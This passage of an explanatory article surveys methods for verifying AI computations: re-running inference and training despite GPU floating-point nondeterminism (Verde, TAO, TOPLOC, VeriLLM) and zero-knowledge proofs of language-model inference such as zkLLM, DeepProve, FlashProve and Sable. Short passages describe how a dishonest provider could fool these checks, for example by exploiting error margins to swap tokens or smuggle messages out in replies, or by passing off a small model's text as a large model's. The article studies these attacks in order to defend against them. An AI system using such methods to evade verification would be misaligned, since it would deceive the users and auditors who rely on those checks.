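One open question is who will pay the provers, who would work for free in the optional phase. *An Ethereum Prover Market Proposal* suggests that the builder, the party that assembles a block, should deposit a prize in a contract while building the block. Anyone who submits a proof could collect part of the prize in the next slot, the 12-second period for the following block. The validators who vote on blocks would enforce the payment. This would protect the builder from paying for a proof that never arrives, and the prover from working unpaid. Ethereum has not adopted this research proposal.

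Francis (2026) reported in June, in *Consensys CEO Joe Lubin Sets 3–5 Year Timeline*, that Joseph Lubin, a co-founder of Ethereum and the head of Consensys, expects Ethereum to be based fully on zero-knowledge proofs within three to five years, between 2029 and 2031. Consensys develops the validity rollup Linea, so Lubin has a commercial interest in this outcome. His forecast is plausible in terms of speed, because four consumer graphics cards can already prove most Ethereum blocks in time. Making the proofs secure enough for thousands of nodes to stop re-running blocks is harder, since a soundness bug could then make them all accept the same false block.

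## Checking AI computations by re-running them when challenged

Fraud proofs save the most computation over validity proofs when the task is computationally heavy and has few watchers, as most AI work does. But bisection works only if all honest parties get exactly the same result, and on AI hardware they often don't.

### Why honest machines disagree

Computers store most of the numbers in an AI model in *floating-point* form, as a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent that sets the scale. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so a machine has to round any odd result. Suppose two machines add 256, 1 and 1 in different orders and round after each addition:

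```
(256 + 1) + 1   becomes   256 + 1   becomes   256
256 + (1 + 1)   becomes   256 + 2   becomes   258
```

The first machine gets 257, which is halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. The same thing happens when it adds the second 1. Both machines followed the rules of floating-point arithmetic but got different answers.

Each entry in a product of two large matrices is a sum of thousands of terms. A GPU splits these sums among many small processors and then combines the parts. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that the order of addition, which affects rounding, depends on the GPU model, the software version and the size of the *batch*, the group of requests processed together. The numbers behind a user's reply can therefore depend on how many other requests are in the batch, though in Cankaya's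 tests they never depended on the content of those requests.

Small differences grow as they pass through a model's layers. When Cankaya ran a seven-billion-parameter model with two versions of NVIDIA's software, the values inside the model differed by 1 to 5%. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and if two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks and all the text that follows. Training has the same problem. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained models on three types of GPU with the same data, in the same order, from the same random seed, and got different models.

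Suppose an honest provider uses one type of GPU and an honest challenger uses another. Their results differ only in the last digits, but the hashes of those results are completely different. Bisection leads them to the first operation that they rounded differently. The referee adds the numbers in its own order and rules against anyone whose order gave a different result, possibly the honest provider. An attacker could look for such cases and collect honest providers' deposits.

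### Repeating a run under the same conditions

The easiest remedy is to record the conditions of the run and recreate them. Cankaya repeated runs on two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without changing their code. The results matched to the last bit when he kept the same GPU model, software, number format, batch size and division of the work among GPUs. They also matched across two GPUs of the same model. The exceptions came from software that lets processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which he found only in some routines for compressed models.

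A provider therefore has to record its GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it split the model across GPUs, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per pass through the model.

The checker then needs the same GPU model or a program that imitates it. Cankaya wrote an emulator that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a four-billion-parameter model, it matched all 71 million values he compared. He estimates that emulation needs at least ten times as much computation as the arithmetic alone. The emulator does not cover training.

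A provider can also change its software so that its outputs depend on fewer conditions. Estimates of the overhead vary, partly because the systems guarantee different things. Cankaya cites a 2025 system from Thinking Machines Lab that made replies independent of batch size but processed about 20% fewer tokens a second. He also cites DeepSeek's 2026 report on its V4 models, in which DeepSeek describes the overhead of its own version as minimal.

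Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang's *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* measures how much making runs repeatable slows training for a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs. Each training step took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. Most of the extra time went into the attention layers, which compare every token with the ones before it.

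These tests left out *tensor parallelism*, which large training runs usually need. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the work of a single layer and add up their partial results. The best repeatable method that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found for these additions reduced communication speed between GPUs by 64%, which they estimate could make each step take 6 to 10% longer. They propose writing custom software to avoid this slowdown.

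A computation that gives the same result every time on one type of GPU may give a different result on another. If only people with the provider's GPU model can challenge a result, fewer people can act as watchers, so several research groups have tried to make different GPUs produce matching results.

### Finding the disputed operation in a training run

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier systems that locate a dispute within a neural network's operations, including opML, an early prototype by Conway, So, Yu and Wong (2024). *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), from the computing company Gensyn, extended the method to training. It uses refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same job to two or more providers, at least one of which must be honest.

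A training run is a chain of steps. In each step, the model processes some data, measures its error and adjusts its weights. A step consists of thousands of *operators*, such as matrix multiplications, arranged in a graph that shows which results feed into which operators. The referee first looks for the step where the providers diverged, then for the operator within that step.

In a run of 10,000 steps with 5,000 operators each, bisection needs about 14 rounds to find the disputed step, since 2^14 is 16,384, and about 13 more to find the disputed operator, since 2^13 is 8,192. After these 27 rounds, the referee runs one operator out of 50 million.

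Verde uses fewer rounds and sends more hashes in each. Hashing the whole model after every step would take too long. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, hashing the weights and the other values that training updates takes about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 processor, or nearly 42 hours for 10,000 steps. The providers can instead save and hash a checkpoint every 100 steps, which reduces the total hashing time to 25 minutes. In a dispute, they send the referee these 100 hashes, re-run the 100 steps after the last checkpoint on which they agree, and send a hash for each of those steps. They then re-run the disputed step and send about 160 kilobytes of hashes, one for each of its 5,000 operators. The dispute takes three exchanges, and each provider re-runs only about 1% of the training. But the providers need to store the 100 checkpoints, which take up about three terabytes for the weights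 alone.

Each operator's hash covers a record of the operation, its place in the graph, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee looks at the first record on which the providers disagree:

- If the operation or its place in the graph differs, the referee checks which record matches the model that the client specified.
- If an input differs, the referee traces it to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operator on which both providers agreed.
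- If only the output differs, the referee runs the operator.

A provider can't change its operator records between the two stages, because the hash it gave for each step is the Merkle root of that step's records. Arun and colleagues estimate that running one operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee can split a very large matrix multiplication further, into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

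A smart contract can't easily act as the referee, because Ethereum's virtual machine has no floating-point arithmetic. Arun and colleagues left an on-chain referee for future work.

### Making different GPUs add in the same order

Verde requires honest providers to get identical results, and Gensyn built a software library called RepOps to ensure this. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so a GPU can compute many entries at once without changing the results. RepOps keeps this parallelism but adds the terms within each entry in a fixed order. It also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials, which GPUs may approximate differently.

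The fixed order leaves parts of the GPU idle. For large matrices, multiplication took about 35% longer on a T4 GPU and 60 to 70% longer on an RTX 3090, although the paper's introduction gives a figure below 30%. Small matrices took about three times as long as usual. The cost for whole models also varied widely:

| Model | GPU | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
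| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100 | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

The prover and the watcher both incur this overhead. For the one-billion-parameter model on an A100, training with one watcher takes 2 × 1.67, or about 3.3, times as much compute as a single ordinary run. That is still far less than a validity proof requires, which Arun and colleagues put at 10,000 or more times the compute of the original run.

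All these tests used one GPU and 32-bit numbers. Large models usually run on many GPUs in 16-bit or smaller formats, which GPUs process much faster. The slowdown compared with normal practice would therefore be larger than the table shows. Arun and colleagues chose 32 bits because more hardware follows the same standard for that format. They had not yet extended RepOps to several GPUs.

### Copying the trainer's rounding

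Another approach is to compute with extra digits and then round them away, since the differences between GPUs start in the last few digits. Two GPUs that calculate in 64 bits and round to 32 will usually get the same result, but their results can still differ when a value is almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers.

Srivastava and colleagues show the problem in smaller formats. Adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32 bits and then rounding to 16 bits gives 23.390625 in one order and 23.375 in another. The two results are neighbouring 16-bit numbers, and the true sum is so close to their midpoint that a tiny error in the 32-bit total determines which way it rounds.

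In their solution, the trainer logs how it rounded. When a value is close to a midpoint, the trainer records "up" or "down", and an auditor who re-runs the training rounds the same way. When a value is close to a number that the smaller format can represent, the trainer records "ignore". Suppose the trainer's value is just below 23.390625 and the auditor's is just above it. Both round to 23.390625 without an instruction, but an auditor told to round up would get the next number, 23.40625.

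Srivastava and colleagues tested the method by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The method gave identical models for every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU. It made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

Storage is the bigger obstacle. Even after compression, the log took up 20 megabytes per training step for GPT-2 and 96 for ResNet-50. A full ResNet-50 run of 100 passes over the data has about 78,000 steps, so its log would need about 7.5 terabytes, while the model's weights take up less than 100 megabytes. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, so almost all of the log goes unused, but the trainer can't tell in advance which values will need correcting.

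Arun and colleagues object that the disagreements aren't guaranteed to stay within the extra digits. The log also gives a dishonest trainer some influence over the result. A trainer that knows which GPU the auditor will use could find the values near a midpoint, try different combinations of "up" and "down", and keep the model it likes best. The trainer still has to use the agreed data and settings, and Srivastava and colleagues found that rounding differences change a model less than shuffling its training data does. They leave open what a determined trainer could achieve this way.

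### Allowing a margin of error

TAO, a system by Yao and colleagues, accepts any result close enough to the challenger's rather than trying to remove the differences, so providers can use ordinary GPU software. The settings TAO needs slowed inference by 0.3% on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model.

TAO uses two margins of error for each operator. The first comes from the mathematics of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, each rounding changes a result by at most a fraction *u* = 2^-24 of its size. For a sum of *n* terms, added one after another, the total error is at most about

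(*n* − 1) × *u* × (sum of the terms' sizes).

For 4,096 terms of size 1, the limit is about 1.0. It assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and that none of them cancel. If the errors are random and independent, many do cancel, and with 99.93% confidence the total is at most about

4 × *u* × √*n* × (sum of the terms' sizes),

or 0.06 in this example. Even this is generous. If half the terms are positive and half negative, the sum itself may be close to zero, but the limit stays the same because it depends only on the terms' sizes.

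To set the second margin, Yao and colleagues ran each model on four types of GPU, recorded how much each operator's results differed, and multiplied the largest differences by three. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the mathematical limits.

In a dispute, the provider cuts the model's graph into slices, and the challenger picks the first slice whose output differs by more than the measured margin. They repeat this on the chosen slice until a single operator remains, which takes 13 steps for Qwen3-8B when the provider cuts in half each time. The provider loses if its output for that operator falls outside the mathematical limit. Otherwise, the challenger can ask a committee to re-run the operator and vote on whether the output is within the measured margin.

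Relying on a committee makes TAO's guarantee weaker than a rollup's. On a rollup, one honest challenger can defeat any number of dishonest participants, but TAO needs an honest majority on its committee to reject a false result that stays within the mathematical limit.

Yao and colleagues tested how much a cheat could do within the margins. They adjusted the output of every operator by as much as the margins allowed, choosing the changes most likely to make the model give a particular wrong answer. The table gives the highest success rate for each model in any group of targets:

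| Margin | BERT-large (text) | ResNet-152 (images) | Qwen3-8B (language) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case limit | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |
| Limit for random errors | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Measured differences × 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured margin also produced no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. But the attacks on Qwen3-8B had difficult targets. Even in the easiest group, the attacker's target token started about 18 points behind the model's first choice, where each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Failed attacks within the measured margin closed about two points of this gap. If an attack promoting the model's second choice gained as much, a provider could swap the top two tokens whenever the first was less than about eight times as likely as the second. Yao and colleagues suggest settling near-ties by a rule fixed in advance, such as alphabetical order, which would leave the provider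 less choice.

Cankaya objects to margins of error in principle, because a provider with something to hide can exploit any difference the checker has to tolerate, for example to smuggle a message out in its replies or to run extra work on the same machines. If the checker can predict every bit, the provider has no such difference to exploit, and the rounding also reveals which hardware and software it used. Exact prediction matters most when the prover is a well-funded adversary, such as a government that has agreed to limit its AI development. A customer who wants to know whether a provider swapped in a cheaper model can tolerate much larger differences.

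A TAO dispute requires little computation from the challenger, at most about as much as generating one token with Qwen3-8B. It uses only about 2.2 million gas, or $6.50 at the prices used earlier. Recording a result on Ethereum before any dispute takes 226,000 gas, or 68 cents, which is far more than a typical chatbot reply costs to generate. A provider would have to combine many replies into one record or use something cheaper than Ethereum, which TAO's design allows.

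New GPUs and software updates can also push honest results outside the measured margins, so somebody has to keep repeating the measurements.

### Comparing activations with a re-run

For inference, a checker can do much less work than the provider did. A model has to generate a reply one token at a time, but a checker who already has the reply can feed the whole text through the model in a single pass. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work estimating that this can be up to 100 times faster.

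The checker compares *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Storing all of them would take too much space. For a model with eight billion parameters, the last layer alone produces 262 kilobytes of activations for every 32 tokens. TOPLOC, from the company Prime Intellect, reduces this to 258 bytes. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer and finds a polynomial that passes through them, with each activation's position as *x* and its value as *y*. The provider then commits to the polynomial's 128 coefficients, which take two bytes each.

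The checker has to measure how close the two sets of numbers are, so the provider can't use an ordinary hash. TOPLOC uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least. Small ones often come from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error. Among the 64 largest activations in Ong and colleagues' tests, 99.2% had the same exponent in both runs, compared with 91.5% of all activations.

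Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC with 2,000 prompts and four models. It accepted every reply from the right model and rejected every reply from a different one. It also caught every hidden change to the prompt, including an instruction to praise tacos, and every attempt to pass off 16-bit arithmetic as 32-bit. Replies computed as claimed passed even when the checker used a different type of GPU.

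These perfect scores are for providers who did not try to fool the test. Ong and colleagues describe an easy way to do so: a provider can have a small model write the reply, then run the large model over the finished text to get the right activations. This takes little compute because, as in checking, the large model processes the whole text in a single pass. TOPLOC therefore establishes that the large model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. TOPLOC also has trouble telling 8-bit arithmetic from 16-bit, and using 8-bit instead would save a provider money.

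*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) uses the same kind of re-run in a network of paid checkers. Most replies are honest, so a checker might skip the work and approve everything. To prevent this, each checker must commit to the activations it computed and then reveal randomly chosen ones, which a smart contract compares with the provider's. Checkers also compare the provider's tokens with the ones the model would choose, which makes it harder to pass off a small model's text as the larger model's. A provider that loses the vote can appeal once to a larger group of checkers. The system relies on most checkers being honest.

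To set their thresholds, Wang and colleagues compared runs of a seven-billion-parameter model on an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA RTX 5090. Of 1,024 activations, 30 had different exponents on the two machines. When the provider secretly used a compressed version of the model, 170 did. The threshold is 5%, or about 51 activations, so the honest run passes and the compressed model fails.

They estimate that checking takes about 1% as much computation as inference. In a test with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token reply, the checkers' pass took 33 of 1,372 milliseconds, or 2.4%, and recording the outcome on a blockchain took another 15 milliseconds. Several checkers examine each reply, so the total computation is higher than these times suggest.

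### What the checker needs

A checker needs the model's weights to re-run a computation. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Qwen3-8B, but many companies keep theirs secret. Srivastava and colleagues note that only auditors whom the company trusts with its weights could check training based on a closed model. Yao and colleagues designed TAO for open models, or for closed ones whose owners give approved checkers access.

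The checker also needs the inputs. Rollups publish theirs, but few people would publish their conversations with a chatbot, and companies rarely publish their training data. A chatbot user already has the conversation but usually lacks the hardware to re-run the model.

Yao and colleagues assume that a challenger has about as much computing power as the provider. A single GPU is enough to check one reply from a small model. A challenger who wants to check every step of a large training run needs a cluster comparable to the provider's for about as long as the original run took. Resolving a dispute in Verde repeats only about 1% of the training, but the challenger must already have repeated all of it to know that the result is wrong. Checking only a sample of the steps would take less computation.

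A company that keeps its weights secret therefore decides who can challenge it. One honest challenger is still enough, but only if the company has given that challenger access to the weights.

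## Proving AI computations cryptographically

With a validity proof, a company can let anyone check its model's replies while keeping the weights secret. The checker needs neither the weights nor a GPU, but producing the proof takes the company far more computation than running the model. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, can prove replies from a model with 400 billion parameters, using about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model.

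### Proving a run of a transformer

Nearly all language models are *transformers*. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from different tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication.

The prover commits to the model's weights once and reuses that commitment for every request. Each time, it runs the model, records the intermediate values, and proves that every layer's output follows from its input.

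Matrix products suit the sumcheck protocol because each entry of a product is a sum. If *C* = *AB*, the polynomials that encode the three matrices satisfy

*C*(*x*, *y*) = sum over *k* of *A*(*x*, *k*) × *B*(*k*, *y*).

The verifier picks a random point (*x*, *y*), and sumcheck reduces the sum to one value of *A* and one value of *B*. If *B* contains weights, the prover opens the weight commitment to confirm the value of *B*. *A* usually contains the output of an earlier step, so the prover must prove its value next. The prover continues like this from the model's output back to the prompt, which the verifier already has.

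Proving a matrix product with sumcheck takes much less work than proving each multiplication. In the language model Qwen2.5-32B, one feed-forward matrix has 5,120 rows and 27,648 columns, and applying it to 4,096 tokens takes about 580 billion multiplications. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a form of sumcheck in which the prover's work grows only with the number of entries in the two input matrices, here about 163 million. A zkVM would have to prove all 580 billion multiplications as processor instructions, so the provers that can handle large models use equations written for matrix products.

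Exponentials, square roots and the curves that the feed-forward step applies to each number are harder, because engineers can't write them as a few additions and multiplications. The prover instead looks them up in a fixed table, as a zkVM does for awkward operations. To show that every input and output it used is in the table, it first turns each pair into a single number. Suppose it looked up the entries 2, 2 and 5 in a table containing 1, 2 and 5. The verifier picks a random *X*, and the prover shows that

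1/(*X* + 2) + 1/(*X* + 2) + 1/(*X* + 5) = 0/(*X* + 1) + 2/(*X* + 2) + 1/(*X* + 5).

The numerators on the right count how often the prover used each entry. A false entry of 7 would add 1/(*X* + 7) on the left, and no choice of counts could make the two sides equal except at a few values of *X*. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) uses this method because a GPU can compute all the fractions in parallel.

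The method fails if there are too many lookups, because in a field of *p* elements, *p* copies of the false entry add up to *p*/(*X* + 7), which is zero. Sable's field has about 2.1 billion elements, and a 16,384-token sequence needs about 700 billion lookups. Solberg therefore splits them into groups of fewer than *p* lookups.

A table can't hold every case of *softmax*, the function that turns a token's attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so each result depends on every score in the row. In zkLLM, the prover subtracts the same number from every score, chosen so that the exponentials of the shifted scores add up to 1. For the scores 2 and 1, that number is about 2.313. The shifted scores are −0.313 and −1.313, and their exponentials are 0.731 and 0.269. The verifier checks that the results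 add up to 1, within rounding, and doesn't have to check how the prover found 2.313.

Each exponential now depends on a single number, but a table for 24-bit inputs would still have 16.8 million rows. Sun and colleagues split the input into digits and use the rule that *e*^(*a* + *b*) = *e*^*a* × *e*^*b*. With three 8-bit digits, the prover looks up one value in each of three 256-row tables and multiplies the results. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) packages proofs of such functions as components that engineers can reuse in different models.

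*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the prover, like a TOPLOC checker, can process the prompt and the finished reply in a single pass. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the prover then shows that no other token scored higher than the chosen one at any position in the reply.

### Converting the model to integers

A finite field has no fractions, so engineers multiply the model's numbers by a fixed scale and round them, which is a form of *quantisation*. With a scale of 256, a weight of 0.3127 becomes 80. The product of two scaled numbers has a scale of 256 × 256, so the prover has to divide it by 256 and round again.

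The prover proves the division by supplying a quotient and a remainder. If the product is 20,517, it supplies 80 and 37, and the verifier checks that 20,517 = 256 × 80 + 37. The verifier must also check, using a table, that the remainder is between 0 and 255. Without that check, the prover could supply 79 and 293, which satisfy the same equation. This example rounds down, but adding 128 to the product before dividing would round to the nearest whole number.

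Sums must also stay smaller than the field's size, because two whole numbers that differ by *p* are the same field element, and a dishonest prover could substitute one for the other. Solberg sets limits for every operation in Sable. For example, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers is at most about 529 million, well below the field's 2.1 billion elements.

The resulting proof covers only the integer model. If a provider serves users a floating-point version instead, the proof doesn't show that this version produced their replies. The two versions often disagree. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B in Sable picked a different next token from the 16-bit original at 13.7% of positions. For FlashProve's integer model, Solberg gives disagreement rates of 6.8% and 9.4% on two sets of text.

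Suppose a provider serves the 16-bit model, and the integer version disagrees with it at 6.8% of positions, each independent of the others. The chance that the two agree on every token of a 100-token reply is 0.932^100, or about one in 1,100. The disagreement rate would probably be lower on text the model generated, where its next-token predictions tend to be more confident, but the provider still couldn't prove many honest replies exactly.

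The simplest solution is to serve the integer model, which need not be much less capable than the original. Integer versions of two newer models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The provider would need inference software that computes exactly the integer function in the proof, including every rounding. Users would then get bit-for-bit evidence about the model they used.

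Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that production services run floating-point software that providers have spent years making fast. Song proposes keeping that software and proving that each checked operation is within a rounding margin of the correct result. The guarantee is weaker because the system proves only a sample of the work and by default tolerates errors in up to just under half of it.

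### Early provers

zkLLM was the first prover designed for large language models. In 2024, it took under 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed a 2,048-token prompt, on one A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory. The proof was smaller than 200 kB, and checking it took one to three seconds. Xia and colleagues later tested a refactored public release of the code and found that it didn't tie the proof to the values of the weights. A run with altered weights still passed, so that release could not have shown which model a provider used.

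In 2025, zkGPT took 21.8 seconds to prove one pass of GPT-2 on a CPU server. Gailly and colleagues describe it as a partial implementation that covered a single token. Their own system, DeepProve, proves every token of a reply. On CPU servers, it proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the top speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

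When Xia and colleagues repeated one of DeepProve's published tests, they reached 57 tokens a minute instead of 64, so its reported speeds seem realistic. But they couldn't get it to prove a seven-billion-parameter model in any configuration they tried.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way to check which model wrote a reply. A routing service might secretly send requests to a cheaper model, for example, or an attacker might tamper with the reply on its way to the user. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built the system with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

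The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, meaning its layers contain many alternative feed-forward networks and each token goes through only a few. About 17 billion parameters are active for any one token, and the prover's work depends on this smaller number. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the prover needs about 290 GB of main memory and moves the weights from there onto a single 80 GB GPU in layer-sized pieces.

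Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The provider then proves requests in batches, with at most 1,024 tokens per request. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives these speeds for one H100 GPU and 24 processor cores:

| Requests in a batch | Tokens proved per second | Time to prove the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 59 seconds |
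| 24 | 111 | 3 minutes 41 seconds |
| 64 | 123 | 8 minutes 51 seconds |

Batches of 64 are unreliable on cards with 80 GB of memory, so a batch of 24 is the practical choice. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, proving one request in such a batch costs about 0.8 cents. Each proof is 18.78 MB, and a user can check it in about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads or 21 seconds with one. The user also has to download a 6.5 MB commitment once.

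The prover used about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the same model with vLLM in 8-bit arithmetic on eight H100s. The figure rose to about 94 at the heaviest load tested, because a busy server handles more tokens per second on each GPU. Song notes that the baseline is the time the server takes to process a prompt. Writing a reply takes longer per token, so the overhead would be lower for a service that mostly writes long replies. By the break-even formula, proving with an overhead of 72 is cheaper only if about 72 watchers would otherwise re-run every request, or if waiting for a challenge is very expensive.

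FlashProve is nevertheless a large advance. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports only one previous proof for Maverick, which took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. Anthropic calls its work intermediate progress, and the system still has important gaps.

The speed of 111 tokens a second counts all the tokens the model processes, but by default each proof checks only one output token, confirming that it was the one the model rated most likely to come next. Checking a 100-token reply would therefore take 100 proofs. According to Solberg, an optional setting checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, but its test is looser than requiring each token to be the most likely one. FlashProve also can't check random sampling, which many services use to vary their replies. If a provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still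 passes.

The 1,024-token limit includes the prompt. It rules out most work with long documents and most AI agents, which often process many thousands of tokens.

### What FlashProve's Lean proofs cover

Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. Claude's design choices can be hard to audit, so the team used the proof assistant Lean to prove three properties of the protocol: honest proofs pass, false ones fail except with negligible probability, and the proofs don't reveal the weights.

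FlashProve has two verifiers. One is written in Lean and is slow, but it comes with a Lean-checked proof that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. The other is written in C++ and is faster, for everyday use. The two gave the same answer on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ verifier is correct, though it could still contain a mistake that the tests didn't trigger.

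As Pogorelec reports, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises testing AI-generated Lean code before drawing conclusions from it.

Nobody has formally verified the prover. Users don't have to trust its code, because a bug in it can't make a correct verifier accept a false reply. The provider does have to trust the code, because the provider's secrets depend on the prover generating and using random numbers correctly. A prover that reused random numbers could leak weights through proofs that passed every check.

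### Other large-model provers

Attestable, a company that sells proofs of inference, published figures for Google's Gemma 4 31B in August 2026. It says it can prove 53 tokens a second on one H100, handling one request at a time, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that Attestable calls the system an alpha version and limits it to 16,000 tokens and integer-quantised models. By 12 August, the company had not named its proof system or published any code or sample proofs that outsiders could test, so they couldn't check the speed or security of its proofs.

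Solberg's Sable is open source and covers more of a reply than FlashProve does. It checks every generated token, the rule for when to stop, and random sampling. The client supplies a value that helps determine the seed, which prevents the provider from choosing convenient random numbers. On one RTX PRO 6000 GPU, proving a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model in Sable's own software, depending on the length and number of sequences.

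Sable's proofs are much larger, at 134.8 MiB for that sequence, and checking one takes 19 seconds on a single processor core. They also don't keep the weights secret.

| System | Date | Model | Hardware | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion parameters | One A100 | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
| zkGPT | 2025 | GPT-2 | CPU server | 21.8 seconds for one pass |
| DeepProve | 2026 | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 86 tokens a minute |
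| Attestable | August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 | 53 tokens a second |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
| Sable | November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

The rows can't be ranked fairly, because the systems prove different claims about different models at different security levels. Even so, proofs now clearly cover much larger models. In 2024, a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model was a record, and in 2026 a single GPU can prove runs of a model with 400 billion parameters. *AViD Workshop 2026* summarises a talk by the researcher Bing-Jyue Chen on how the gap between proving a model's run and running the model has narrowed over two years, making real-time proofs for the most advanced models increasingly plausible.

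### Where the time goes

As in a zkVM, the prover has to account for every intermediate value. For a 16,384-token sequence, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers. These are too many to fit in memory at once, so it works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes values instead of storing them.

AI chips get much of their speed from special units that multiply matrices of small numbers, but most provers don't use these units. Some newer systems use them by breaking field arithmetic into small matrix products. An integer model could save more work if the same integer computation that produces the user's output also produced the values the prover needs.

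Xia and colleagues timed the steps of several provers. The table shows two of the longer steps for seven-billion-parameter models: computing the intermediate values in the form the proof needs, and opening the commitments. VeriLoRA is a prover for fine-tuning.

| Prover | Input length in tokens | Computing the values | Opening commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 1,024 | 32% | 35.9% |
| zkLLM | 2,048 | 44.0% | 25.5% |
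| VeriLoRA | 64 | 3.6% | 46.7% |
| VeriLoRA | 2,048 | 16.0% | 26.1% |

The share spent on openings falls as inputs get longer because the time to open the weights stays fixed. For VeriLoRA, opening the weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length tested, while opening the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds at 64 tokens and 54.6 at 2,048. Batching similarly spreads fixed time over more tokens, which helps explain why FlashProve proves over six times as many tokens per second with 24 requests as with one.

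Provers have different bottlenecks, so removing one would not speed them all up. In one of Xia and colleagues' tests, sumcheck took 80 to 85% of the time, while in another system committing took 56%. They also made four software changes to zkLLM. Some helped and others hurt, and together the changes reduced the proving time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

Specialised hardware has so far been designed mostly for other workloads. Of the twenty accelerator designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had been tried on machine learning, all with image-recognition networks much simpler than a large language model. None was built around the table lookups that took 27 to 39% of VeriLoRA's time.

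### Keeping the weights secret

Each time the prover opens its commitment, it can reveal something about the weights, so zero-knowledge systems mix random numbers into the committed data.

Suppose a provider wants to hide a single weight, 5, using arithmetic in the field of 11 elements. It picks a random number, 3, and commits to the polynomial 5 + 3*X*. The weight is the value at *X* = 0, which the provider never opens. If a verifier asks for the value at *X* = 2, it gets 11, which is 0 in this field. This answer reveals nothing about the weight, because for each of the 11 possible weights, exactly one random number would give the same answer. But if another verifier asks for the value at *X* = 1 and gets 8, the two can combine their answers to work out the polynomial and recover the weight.

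A provider that uses only this kind of masking therefore needs at least one random number for each position it will ever open. FlashProve's commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. After that, the provider needs a new commitment.

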